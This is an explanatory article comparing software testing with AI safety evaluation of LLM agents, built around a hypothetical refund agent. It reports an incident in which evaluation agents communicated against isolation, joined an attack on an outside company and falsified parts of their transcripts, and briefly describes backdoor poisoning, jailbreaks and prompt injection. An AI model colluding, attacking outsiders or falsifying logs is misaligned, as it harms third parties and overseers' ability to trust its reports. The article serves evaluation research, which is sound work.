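# Software testing of AI systems and AI safety evaluation: differences in test units, metrics and lifecycle, and proposals for joining them

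## Software testing and AI safety evaluation: what each checks

Software testing runs a program on chosen inputs to find out whether it behaves as it should. AI safety evaluation measures whether an AI model, or a system that contains one, can cause harm or tends to, including when somebody attacks it. Testing developed alongside software engineering, which became a profession in the late 1960s. Safety evaluation is newer and developed from machine-learning research on the security, privacy and fairness of trained models.

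Software testing and AI safety evaluation are now both applied to applications built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text plausibly. An LLM application wraps ordinary code around the model so that it can look things up, remember a conversation and act through other software. The application is called an agent when the model chooses the steps itself. Anyone who ships an agent needs to know both that it works and that it does no harm, but the people who know how to check these things belong to two fields with different habits. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two fields are structurally disconnected.

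In a hypothetical example, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes in a chat window, and the agent finds the order, reads the refund policy, then issues a refund, refuses, or passes the case to an employee. The agent must follow two rules: customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery, and the agent may pay out at most $200 without an employee's approval.

### Specifications, test cases and oracles

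Those two rules are part of a specification, a statement of what the software should do. A small function in the agent's code takes the delivery date and the request date and returns yes or no. A tester calls it with a gap of 30 days and expects yes, then with 31 days and expects no. Testing values on either side of a limit is called boundary value analysis, and testers do it because many faults occur there.

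*SWEBOK v4*, a guide to software engineers' shared knowledge, defines a test case as everything needed to run a test: the input values, execution conditions, procedure and expected outcome. Input values alone are often not enough, because the system's response to the same input can depend on its state. A request to refund order 1001 should succeed the first time and fail the second, so the test case has to state whether the retailer has already refunded the order. A set of test cases is called a test suite.

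The oracle is the part of a test that decides whether the observed behaviour is acceptable. It can be a person or a mechanism, and its verdict is pass, fail or, if it cannot decide, inconclusive. For the date function, the oracle is just the "yes" or "no" that the tester wrote down beforehand. But there is no single right answer to write down for the paragraph in which the agent explains to a customer why she gets no money, and this causes much of the difficulty in testing LLM applications.

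Software is tested at several levels. A unit test checks one separately testable piece, such as the date function. An integration test checks that pieces fit together, for example that the order database supplies dates in the format the function expects. A system test runs the whole agent, from the chat message to the money in the customer's account. *SWEBOK v4* adds acceptance testing, in which end users usually check whether the product meets their expectations. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of a widely taught certificate for testers, has five levels because it separates integration within a system from integration with outside services.

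Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements. The higher levels add validation, which checks whether the system meets its users' needs in the place where they use it. The refund agent could apply the 30-day rule without error and still fail validation if half the retailer's customers buy presents in November and return them in January.

A test suite is finite and the possible inputs are practically endless, so testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, as Edsger Dijkstra remarked. A fault (a defect) may remain in the code for years without causing a failure (a visibly wrong result). For example, if a date function mishandles 29 February, a suite that tries only dates in June will pass.

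Software testers check for harm as well as function. ISTQB lists security and safety among the quality characteristics that testers should check, alongside usability and speed, and *SWEBOK v4* assigns security and privacy to system testing. But testers need a requirement to test against, and some requirements, such as "Refuse after 30 days", are easy to write down. "Do not let anybody talk you into breaking the rules" is also a requirement, but no list of expected outputs can fully cover it.

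### Attacks, capabilities and tendencies

Safety evaluation contains two lines of work that address rather different questions, and the older is machine-learning security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal (stopping the service, causing wrong results or obtaining private information), by what the attacker controls, and by how much the attacker knows about the system. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or may only be able to send queries. In a security test, these assumptions partly fill the role that a specification has in an ordinary software test, because they define what counts as a fair attempt and what counts as a break.

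Suppose the retailer has fine-tuned its model (trained it further) on old customer chats. In a membership inference attack, an attacker queries the agent to learn whether a particular person's chat was in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker uses queries to learn about the model itself, perhaps enough to build a copy. In poisoning, which happens earlier, the attacker adds invented chats to the training data. These chats might pair an odd phrase with approved refunds, so that the attacker can later use the phrase in a real request. This kind of poisoning is called a backdoor attack, and NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over data both during training and during use.

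Bias tests and jailbreak tests are closer to what a customer could see. In a bias test, an evaluator sends the same request many times, changing only the name or the dialect, and compares how often the agent pays. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, for example by asking it to play a manager with no spending limit. In a related attack, indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in material the agent will read, such as the "reason for return" field on a form.

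NIST's taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. It therefore does not cover an agent that miscounts the days since delivery, although a software tester would look for that error first. Security researchers have no information-theoretic security proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so they use most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

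The second line of work concerns what a model could do and what it tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) credits Toby Shevlane and colleagues with separating, in 2023, the evaluation of dangerous capabilities from that of the tendency to use them harmfully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists capabilities worth assessing, including cyberattack skills, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research, and unconstrained autonomy.

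A capability evaluation can look just like an exam. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, gives the model's accuracy on tests of virology and of knowledge about human pathogens, where human experts score 22% and 31%. The model scored roughly the same as the experts and below the best open models. Unlike on most tests, a high score is the worrying result. No specification sets the score the model should get, so someone has to judge what the score means for risk, given who will have access to the model and what else they would need to cause harm.

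Tendencies, or propensities, need separate measurement because a model may be able to do something and never do it. The same *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without anyone teaching them and that conflict with the intended use. It reports one assessment of this kind, on honesty, which looks for outputs that contradict what the model demonstrably knows. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a mathematical model of propensities and benchmarks for four of them, including risk aversion, a preference for red over blue, and the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Among systems of similar ability, differences in propensity predicted differences in task performance. This is some evidence that the distinction between capability and propensity is real, though a color preference is very different from a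 preference for sabotage.

For the refund agent, a capability evaluation would test whether the model could alter the retailer's payment records with the tools it has. A propensity evaluation would test whether an instruction to keep complaints low leads it to approve forbidden refunds and enter a false reason. Neither evaluation applies to the date function, because it can only return yes or no.

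Dijkstra's limit applies even more strongly to safety evaluation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, and that established methods cannot give high confidence about the worst case. It cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in production.

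### The same words for different things

Software testing and AI safety evaluation share terms but give them different meanings, which is a problem when people from the two fields talk to each other. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu, Zhu and Xing, 2024) compares these meanings.

In machine learning, "validation" means scoring a newly trained model on examples that its developers held back for the purpose. "Testing" means scoring it on a further set to see whether it generalises, and "evaluation" means measuring performance in general. The terms have different meanings for a whole system. Validation means confirming that the system meets its intended uses and its users' expectations. Testing means running the system on selected test cases to see whether it behaves as expected, and includes red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that produce harmful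 behaviour. Evaluation is the broadest term and covers testing, benchmarking, verification, validation and risk assessment, whether or not they involve running the software.

If a data scientist tells the retailer that the refund model "passed validation", she may mean that it scored well on 500 old chats. The retailer's quality manager may take this to mean that staff have tried the agent and are content with it. "Test" is ambiguous in a similar way. A score of 92% may be good on a machine-learning test set, which is a sample, but on a software test suite, which is a list of things that ought to work, it means that 8% of them are broken.

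The wider meanings that Xia and Zhu propose are sensible but not binding. Xia and Zhu treat a test as one kind of evaluation, while *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, treats testing and evaluation as different activities. In its account, testing gives pass/fail verdicts and evaluation gives scores that can change from one day to the next. Software engineering sources also differ, as *SWEBOK v4* limits "testing" to executing software, while ISTQB also includes reviewing documents and code that nobody has run. When reading any reported result, it is safer to check what somebody ran, on which inputs, and who or what judged the outcome.

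### The refund agent in three layers

Ma and colleagues divide an LLM application into three layers. The system shell is the ordinary software around the model. The prompt orchestration layer assembles the text the model reads and tracks the state of the conversation. The inference core consists of the model, the service that runs it, the settings that control how it picks each next word, and its safety mechanisms. Each layer inward behaves less predictably and takes more resources to test.

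| Layer | In the refund agent | Which classical tests apply |
|---|---|---|
| System shell | Chat interface, order lookup, payment tool, retries, handover to an employee | Unit, interface, integration, performance and stress tests, as they stand |
| Prompt orchestration | Joins instructions, policy text, order record and earlier messages into one prompt; shortens long conversations | Logic checks on the deterministic parts, together with judgements of meaning |
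| Inference core | The language model, usually a supplier's black box | None in their usual form; repeated trials and statistical measures take their place |

Testing changes little in the shell, the conventional code around the model. If the payment provider responds slowly and the code retries the payment, the customer must not receive the money twice. An interface test with a fake payment provider can check this, as it could have twenty years ago.

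Only part of the middle layer can be tested with simple checks. A tester can use a yes-or-no check to see whether the refund policy is still in the prompt after the software has shortened a long conversation. Memory also allows simple tests, and *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) gives examples, such as writing data and reading it back, or trying to reach another user's memory. But the tester needs some new kind of oracle to judge whether a summary of twenty messages preserves the customer's meaning.

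The classical assertion that the actual output equals the expected output does not work in the core, because the same request may produce many acceptable replies with different wording. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls correctness "distributional rather than point-valued". A single run therefore provides little information, and the tester has to check how often the agent does the right thing.

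The retailer could put the $200 limit in any of the three layers, and the choice determines what evidence testers can gather that the limit holds. If the payment tool rejects larger amounts, the rule is in the shell, and two unit tests, at $200.00 and $200.01, cover most of what needs checking. If the rule is a sentence in the instructions, a tester can confirm that the sentence reaches the model, but this does not show that the model obeys it. If the retailer relies on having trained the model to be careful with money, only repeated trials will show how careful it is, and a persistent customer with a convincing story may still get $900.

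A fault in one layer can also cause a failure in another. Suppose the order database gives a delivery date as 04/03/2026, meaning 4 March. The orchestration layer copies the date into the prompt, the model interprets it as 3 April, and a customer who is weeks past the refund deadline receives a refund. Each layer might pass its own tests. Ma and colleagues describe how a formatting error in the shell can lead to abnormal model output. They argue that traditional tests may miss this kind of fault, while AI evaluation methods often represent the wider system in too little detail to detect it.

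The boundaries between layers are less clear than the table suggests. The paper assigns safety mechanisms to the core, whereas Xia and Zhu stress guardrails outside the model, such as the cap in the payment tool. The paper supports its scheme by citing agent frameworks with a similar separation, including LangGraph and Microsoft's AutoGen. This is evidence that engineers find the separation natural, but not that failures divide along the same layers.

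### What Ma and colleagues claim

In the abstract of *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma and colleagues compare methods from software engineering and the AI community. They use "Testing AI" to mean software-engineering research that adapts testing ideas to AI models. For instance, DeepXplore compares neural networks to find inconsistent behaviour, and metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs when no right answer is available, such as whether a refund decision stays the same when the request is reworded. They call the AI community's methods "safety analysis". According to the abstract, the comparison reveals "structural disconnects in testing unit abstraction, evaluation metrics, and lifecycle management".

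The body of the paper argues for something else. Its section on the disconnect lists "four systemic mismatches between Testing AI approaches and the needs of LLM applications", so the comparison there runs between one community's methods and the thing in need of testing:

- The methods take a single input sample as the unit, while an agent works through a chain of prompts, memory and tools.
- They assume a short path from input to output, while in a real application filters, system prompts and session memory may cancel the change that the tester made to the prompt.
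- Common metrics, such as BLEU (a score for word overlap that comes from machine translation) and coverage, discriminate poorly between good and bad behaviour.
- Most of the research stops at deployment, although prompts, fine-tuned weights and document collections go on changing afterwards.

Safety analysis methods study only the model and rely on single-turn attacks that may not work after passing through the stages of a real application. They also measure at one point in time, so they can miss risks that build up over a conversation.

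The two accounts support the abstract's three differences unevenly. The communities do differ on the test unit, since one tests an input sample and the other a model. They differ little on lifecycle, because both mostly test only once. On metrics, the section covers only the weaknesses of software testing. If the only problem were that the two fields are cut off from each other, joining them would close the gap. But if each tests less than the deployed application, joining them could still miss what happens between the parts they test. Ma and colleagues suspect this too, since they observe that security methods focus mostly on the inference core and comparatively little on the orchestration layer.

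The paper's "safety analysis" is also narrower than the phrase suggests. Its heading is "AI Security Analysis Methods", and its table of methods covers training-data privacy, model theft, poisoning, supply-chain security, bias, adversarial prompts, explanation of outputs, and watermarking. The table does not include evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as virology exams, or of propensities, such as tests for deception. Even if the paper's thesis holds for jailbreak tests, extending it to these evaluations would need a separate argument.

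The paper is an analysis and reports no experiment, survey of practitioners or count of failures. It proposes four strategies for combining methods and a message protocol for agents, but leaves their effectiveness to later empirical work. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) provides some evidence on the divide. It examined the repositories of 157 agent projects and found conventional tests in 137, but tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks or other adversarial attacks in only 8. This is consistent with engineers testing the software around the model and leaving attacks on the model to others, though companies may keep their red teaming outside these repositories. The study also found tests with some relevance to security or safety in 95 projects, so many agent developers are familiar with the subject.

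*Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021) mapped 248 studies from January 2010 to March 2020 and found that dependability and safety were the properties the field had studied most. This fits poorly with the claim that software engineers attend mainly to functional correctness. The survey period ended before LLM applications became common, so the finding is better evidence of the field's interests than of its current methods. Methods have also begun to move between the fields. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) uses test oracles and combinatorial test construction from software engineering to build safety tests for agents. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether earlier work on the reliability of agents in conventional software applies to agents that run on language models.

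## What counts as a unit under test

The unit under test is the thing whose behaviour one test judges. Ma and colleagues object that software engineers who study AI test an input sample and security researchers test a model, while a customer seeking a refund deals with neither. Whether this objection is fair depends on what can serve as the unit under test.

For ordinary software, the definition of a unit is fairly settled. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* quotes a textbook that defines a unit as "the smallest testable piece of software", at most several hundred lines of code. Unit testing is then the attempt to show that this piece does not meet its specification or departs from its design. The glossary in ISTQB's *Release Notes* (2021) instead defines a component as a part of a system that testers can examine in isolation. Both definitions cover much the same pieces of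 a payroll program, but a language model fits only the second, because anybody can call it on its own but it is in no sense small.

### Five candidates

Suppose a retailer allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer who received headphones 45 days ago tells the retailer's AI refund agent about a stay in hospital, and the agent refunds her $180. Testers could look for this failure in five different units.

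| Unit | One test on the refund agent | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Call the date function with a gap of 45 days and expect "no" | Whether the agent ever calls the function |
| Input sample | Send one message with the hospital story, reword it, and compare the replies | Earlier messages, tools and the order record |
| Model | Score the model's decisions on 500 refund requests, outside the retailer's software | Whatever the retailer's code adds to the prompt or blocks afterwards |
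| Trajectory | Read the record of one run and check that the agent looked up the delivery date before it paid | What the agent would do on another run |
| Agent in its environment | Run the whole agent many times with simulated customers and a copy of the order database, then see who received money | Which part caused a wrong payment |

An input sample and a model are easy to confuse as units under test, because both tests send text to the model. The tester judges one reply or compares two when testing an input sample, but computes a score over many inputs and attributes it to the model when testing a model. For example, "The model refuses 97% of late requests" is a claim about the model, and it remains true whatever the model replied in the headphones example.

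The last unit includes the agent harness, the software around the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines it by four elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control that works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions, such as a payment tool that rejects amounts over $200. "Harness" also has two older meanings that still cause confusion. A test harness is the set of scripts that runs tests on a piece of code, and an evaluation harness runs a model or agent through standard tasks and scores it. Both are outside the system under test, while the agent harness is part of it.

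The environment is everything the agent acts on, here the customer, the order database and the payment provider. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) therefore count the task description, the tool interfaces and the starting state of the environment as parts of an agent's input. A gap in any of them can make the test invalid. If the instructions never mention receipts, but the tester fails every run in which the agent doesn't send one, the score measures how well the agent guesses an unstated requirement.

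### The trajectory written out

Let sₜ be the state of the world at step t, including the database, the customer's account and the agent's stored memory. Let oₜ be what the agent observes at that step, and aₜ what it does, such as reasoning, calling a tool or writing to the customer. A run of n steps is the sequence

τ = (s₀, o₀, a₀, s₁, o₁, a₁, …, sₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ).

The agent picks each action with probability π(aₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), where π represents the model and harness together. The action changes the state of the world from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, possibly with some randomness, and the agent then receives a new observation. The probability of the whole run, p(τ), is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, observations, actions and state changes.

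This notation makes the five units easier to compare. The date function is a small deterministic part of π. An input sample is a single o₀, followed by one reply. The model is π without the harness. A trajectory is one draw from p(τ), and testing the agent in its environment means trying to learn about p(τ) itself.

A log of a run usually contains the observations and actions but not the states. If the log contains "refund issued", the tester knows what the payment tool returned, but has to check the payment provider's records to find out whether money moved. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, the agent benchmarks τ-bench and OSWorld therefore assess the resulting state of the system rather than relying on the agent's final message.

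Testers also need to check the trajectory, because the agent can reach the correct final state by luck. It might skip the date lookup and correctly guess that the customer is within the limit. That customer gets the correct refund, and only the trajectory shows that the next refund may be wrong. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* describes a trajectory check for a drivers' helpline agent. When a customer asks to change their phone number, the test checks that the agent called the customer lookup and then the update tool with the new number. The test ignores the wording of the agent's reply, so testers can reuse it in another language by translating the customer's message.

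### Can the tester isolate the unit?

A passing unit test is good evidence about a larger system only if the tester can isolate the unit and repeat its runs, and if correct units joined through checked interfaces make a mostly correct system. Ordinary code meets these conditions well enough that programmers seldom state them, although concurrent programs and programs that call outside services meet them less well.

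The date function is easy to test in isolation. To isolate code that touches the model or the tools, testers usually replace them with a stub or mock, a stand-in that has the same interface and returns prepared answers. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, recommends unit tests with such stand-ins for small deterministic pieces. It says agent applications tend to rely more on integration tests because they chain many components together.

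Testers can replace the tools to study the model, or replace the model to study everything else. They can also replace the model for only part of a conversation. In another test of the helpline agent, prepared replies take the conversation through a greeting and a vehicle check. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres, and the tester checks whether it books an appointment. This puts the agent in the situation the tester wants to study without relying on the model to reach it. If the tester mocks every component, however, the test no longer shows how the real components work together.

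A stub is also only as accurate as its author's understanding of the real tool. A practitioner's post, *The Integration Test Mirage* (2026), describes an agent that exported 200 records when it should have exported 14,000. The mock had returned all of its 200 records at once, but the real service returned them page by page, and the agent stopped after the first page. Tests can avoid this error by replaying recorded outputs of the real tools, as *The Testing Pyramid Inverts for AI* (2026) recommends. But a recording covers only the calls that the agent made during the recording. If a new version of the refund agent looks up the customer's earlier returns first, the recording contains no response to that call, and the tester has to invent one.

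Isolation in testing also means that one test should not influence another. This failed in an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 went on to take part in an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.

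The evaluators had intended the unit under test to be one agent on one task, but those 1,200 agents behaved as a group. An agent's success could depend on what others had discovered. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, so a failure was poor evidence that an agent lacked the ability. The evaluators also could not treat the runs as 1,200 statistically independent samples. Stubs would not solve this problem, because a capable agent's isolation does not follow from its code as a date function's does. To say that the agent is isolated is to make a security claim about the test environment, which also has to be tested.

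The incident also makes trajectories less reliable as evidence. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. All the tampering the investigators saw was small in scale. The 7% figure does not estimate the rate for agents in general, because the transcripts came only from agents that had joined in the communication. The investigators also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. Still, a tester who judges a run by its log assumes that the agent could not write to the log, and that assumption failed in some of these runs.

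### Can the tester repeat the run?

If a date function fails on 29 February, it will fail every time it is given that date, so the programmer can find out why. An agent's failure can be harder to reproduce because its runs vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents, with three models and two harnesses, on a benchmark of software repair tasks. A score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences led to different ways of solving the problem.

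Testers usually respond by trying to remove the randomness. They can fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, or set the model's temperature to 0, so that it should always pick the most likely next word. This reduces the spread but may not eliminate it. In the same experiments, the standard deviation of the score was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. A retailer who rents a model from a supplier does not control the supplier's machines, where tiny differences in arithmetic can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. A test at temperature 0 is also a poor guide to how the deployed agent will behave if it runs at another setting.

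Scores can vary greatly between runs on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in business software, reports a 28-point difference between two runs of the same agent. In one run the agent completed the stage in an accounting and planning application before it stalled, and in the other it scored zero. Two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one of them could not reproduce it. Variation was highest on tasks that spanned several applications, where an agent has more chances to make an early mistake.

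Replaying a recorded run restores exact repeatability, but only for the judgement of that run. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes running several kinds of checks on traces already recorded in production, which requires no new model calls. Such a check gives the same verdict every time, but because the agent does not run again, the tester learns nothing about what it would do if the customer wrote again.

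El Filali and Bedar treat variability as part of the result. A single run of an agent is hard to repeat, but another tester can remeasure a rate over many runs.

### Do correct units make a correct system?

The premise about composition depends on the interfaces, and in agents the most fragile one is between the model and the code that acts on its output. For example, a model may write a date as "April 17" where a tool accepts only "2026-04-17". The call fails even though the model interpreted the customer's request correctly and the tool works as intended. Bugs at this boundary are common enough that *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) is devoted to them, drawing on issue reports about LLM agents.

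Part of the trouble is that developers have not checked these interfaces. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined ten widely used agents and found that existing tests ran less than half of the harness code that depends on model output. They built a tool that generates tests for this code while following each agent's contracts, meaning the data structures, starting conditions and order of calls that its components expect. The tool found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Conventional tests of functions can therefore still find many bugs in an agent if they target the right functions.

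Even with checked interfaces, errors can accumulate over a long run. If an agent gets each step of a 40-step job right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, the chance of a run with no error is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. For 95% of runs to be error-free, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.87% per step, or one error in roughly 780 steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that agents fixing issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps.

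Multiplying the step success rates gives the exact chance that a whole run succeeds, even if the steps are not independent, as long as 99% is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Testing steps one at a time does not measure that chance. The test gives the model a short, tidy input, while the input at step 35 of a real run includes the accumulated context from 34 earlier steps, and models reason less well over long contexts. If the rate falls to 98% for the last 20 steps, only about 55% of runs finish without a failed step.

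Differences in difficulty between requests push the share of clean runs above 67%. If nine requests in ten are easy, with 99.9% success per step, and the tenth is hard, with 90.9%, the average is still 99%, but about 87% of runs are clean, because most of the errors fall in the hard requests, where hardly any run is clean. In general, if each of 40 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the share of clean runs can be anywhere from 60%, when no run has more than one error, to 99%, when all the errors fall in the same runs.

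A run can still end well if the agent notices and repairs its errors. If it repairs a share r of them, and repairs are independent too, the chance of ending without an unrepaired error is (1 − 0.01(1 − r))⁴⁰. Repairing half of the errors raises this chance from 67% to 82%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 96%. *SaaS-Bench* suggests retries and saved checkpoints to help agents recover. But early errors can also cause later ones. An agent that misreads the request at the start may carry the mistake through every following step. Recovery also helps less with harm than with failure. The refund agent can repeat a wrong database lookup, but it may have no way to recall money from a stranger's account.

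### Changes that vanish and risks that build up

The arithmetic counts each step as right or wrong by itself, but the surrounding software can change a step's input and therefore what a test of that step shows. Ma and colleagues write that the pipeline often neutralises prompt perturbations, the small changes testers make to an input to see whether the output changes. Suppose a tester adds misspellings and a line of manipulative text to a refund request. The shell corrects the spelling, a filter removes the manipulative line, and the orchestration layer adds two pages of policy and the order record. The model receives nearly the same prompt as it would have without the tester's changes, and makes the same decision.

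The tester might conclude that the model is robust even though the change never reached it. Comparing a record of the assembled prompt with the original would reveal this. If the two are the same, the test shows that the filter works on this input but provides no evidence about the model. Ma and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, so "often" is their judgement. Safety on one route also does not establish safety on another. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* found that 152 of 157 agent projects had overlapping routes to similar powers, where a control on one route may not cover another. For example, the retailer's filter may check chat messages but not the return form.

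In the opposite case, every step passes but the run does harm. The payment tool rejects anything over $200, and its unit tests at $200.00 and $200.01 both pass. A customer with a $900 order asks for a refund in five parts, and the agent makes five payments of $180. The function is correct and each call is valid, but the retailer has paid $900 without an employee's approval. To catch this, a test has to cover the sequence of payments, or at least their running total.

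Security researchers describe the same pattern in attacks. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who first gets an agent to retrieve information and later has it use that information to redirect a payment. Defences that examine one message or action at a time have limited success against this. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) notes that harmful intent may become apparent only when one reads earlier requests and tool results together. Having several tools allows more combinations of calls, and *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that checking whether each call is legitimate on its own is no longer enough to determine whether such a system is secure.

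Experiments on older models give this some support. In *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), agents running on GPT-4-turbo were more likely to show safety risks when a simulated malicious user could continue the conversation than when it had only one turn. This held for two of the three collections of attack prompts. Testing one input at a time can thus overstate the danger where the pipeline blocks an attack and understate it where the attacker can build on earlier turns, so no fixed correction converts a single-input result into a result for the whole system.

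### Which units the two fields use in 2026

Most practising software testers mainly test functions, so the claim that their unit is the input sample already described them poorly. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* that deterministic parts such as tools and workflows received over 70% of the testing effort. The part that relies on the model to plan received under 5%, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. The input sample is the unit used in the line of research that produced DeepXplore and metamorphic tests for language models.

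In more recent research, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* argues that testing should be based on the trajectory, and *AgentAssay* tests whole agent workflows over repeated trials. Some developers have also changed what they test. Of the 157 projects in the large-scale study, 78 contained evaluations, benchmarks or something like red teaming, and Google's gemini-cli has evaluations that check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools.

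The other half of the claim, that safety researchers use the model as their unit, is also out of date. *HAICOSYSTEM* had agents with tools interact with simulated users a year before Ma and colleagues wrote. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) goes beyond all five units by assessing the risks from AI developers' internal use of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Safety researchers still test models alone, as in the virology exams for Meta's coding model. They often have good reason to, because a company that releases a model cannot know every harness its customers will build, and changing the harness can change what the model achieves.

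So the contrast no longer describes the research of 2026, but much of Ma and colleagues' underlying complaint still applies to everyday testing. Developers test the pieces of an agent, while benchmarks run the whole agent as a black box. Xiong and colleagues point out that these benchmarks do not show how much of the harness a task has exercised. The behaviour of several steps in sequence falls between these two levels, and the study of 157 projects found that tests of multi-step tool use were much less systematic than conventional regression tests.

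## Whether a model's results hold for the system built on it

A retailer choosing a language model for its refund agent will probably start from the supplier's test results, which might show that the model refuses 97% of late refund requests. The supplier measured this with its own instructions and requests, and without the retailer's order database, conversation memory or payment tool. The retailer wants to know its own agent's refusal rate, which could be higher or lower.

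In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) express a deployed system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the software around the model, and C is the setting, including the users, the task and whoever oversees the work. They imagine two medical services that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The services behave differently even though the weights are identical, so no test of the weights alone could tell them apart.

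This is correct, but it only shows that the harness can matter. If f hardly changed with S and C, the supplier's 97% would be a good enough estimate for the retailer. In 2026, several groups measured how much f changes.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

Evaluators often confuse how good an agent is with how good its model is. Evaluating an agent means testing one model in one harness. Evaluating a model means measuring what it contributes in any harness, so the evaluator has to hold the harness constant across models or average over several harnesses. A retailer that has already built its refund agent only needs to know how good that agent is, while a retailer that wants one model for ten different agents needs to know how good the model is. A leaderboard score comes from a model in a particular harness, but it is easy to misread as a score for the model alone.

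Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far existing leaderboards can answer each question. Their main data are about 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, covering 13 harnesses and 54 models, where the same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two. They added 13 benchmarks from a second collection. Their method, generalizability theory, comes from the measurement of human behaviour and splits the variation in scores by source. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the reliability is

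R = V / (V + T/t + H/h + E/(t·h)).

V is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. T measures how much the models' relative standing shifts from task to task, H measures how much it shifts from harness to harness, and E is the remaining variation. The evaluator uses t tasks and h harnesses. If a harness helps every model equally, its effect doesn't enter the formula, because it doesn't change the models' order.

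When evaluators rank whole agents rather than the underlying models, differences due to the harness are part of what they want to measure. On the same data from the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of agents and between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models.

Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability ("scaffold" is another word for harness). It resembles the agreement between two examiners who mark the same students, with harnesses as the examiners:

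ρ = (V + T/t) / (V + T/t + H + E/t).

A value near 1 means that two randomly chosen harnesses would rank the same models in nearly the same order on the same tasks, and a value near 0 means that the ranking in one harness barely predicts the ranking in another. The estimates ran from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, the 95% intervals are wide, at 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals do not overlap, however, which suggests that the choice of harness matters much more on some benchmarks than on others.

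Adding tasks makes a ranking more reliable only up to a limit. As t grows indefinitely, the terms divided by t vanish and R approaches V / (V + H/h). If H equals V, that limit is 0.5 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.89 with eight. Hardy and colleagues calculate that, with the harnesses actually on the leaderboard, unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

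Testing on more varied benchmarks helped more. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of using one raises the projected reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. The resulting estimates of model quality also matched the order of models on four other benchmarks better than a plain average of scores did, although each comparison included only 6 to 20 models. So models differ in ways that carry over between harnesses and tasks, but a leaderboard with one or two harnesses measures those differences poorly.

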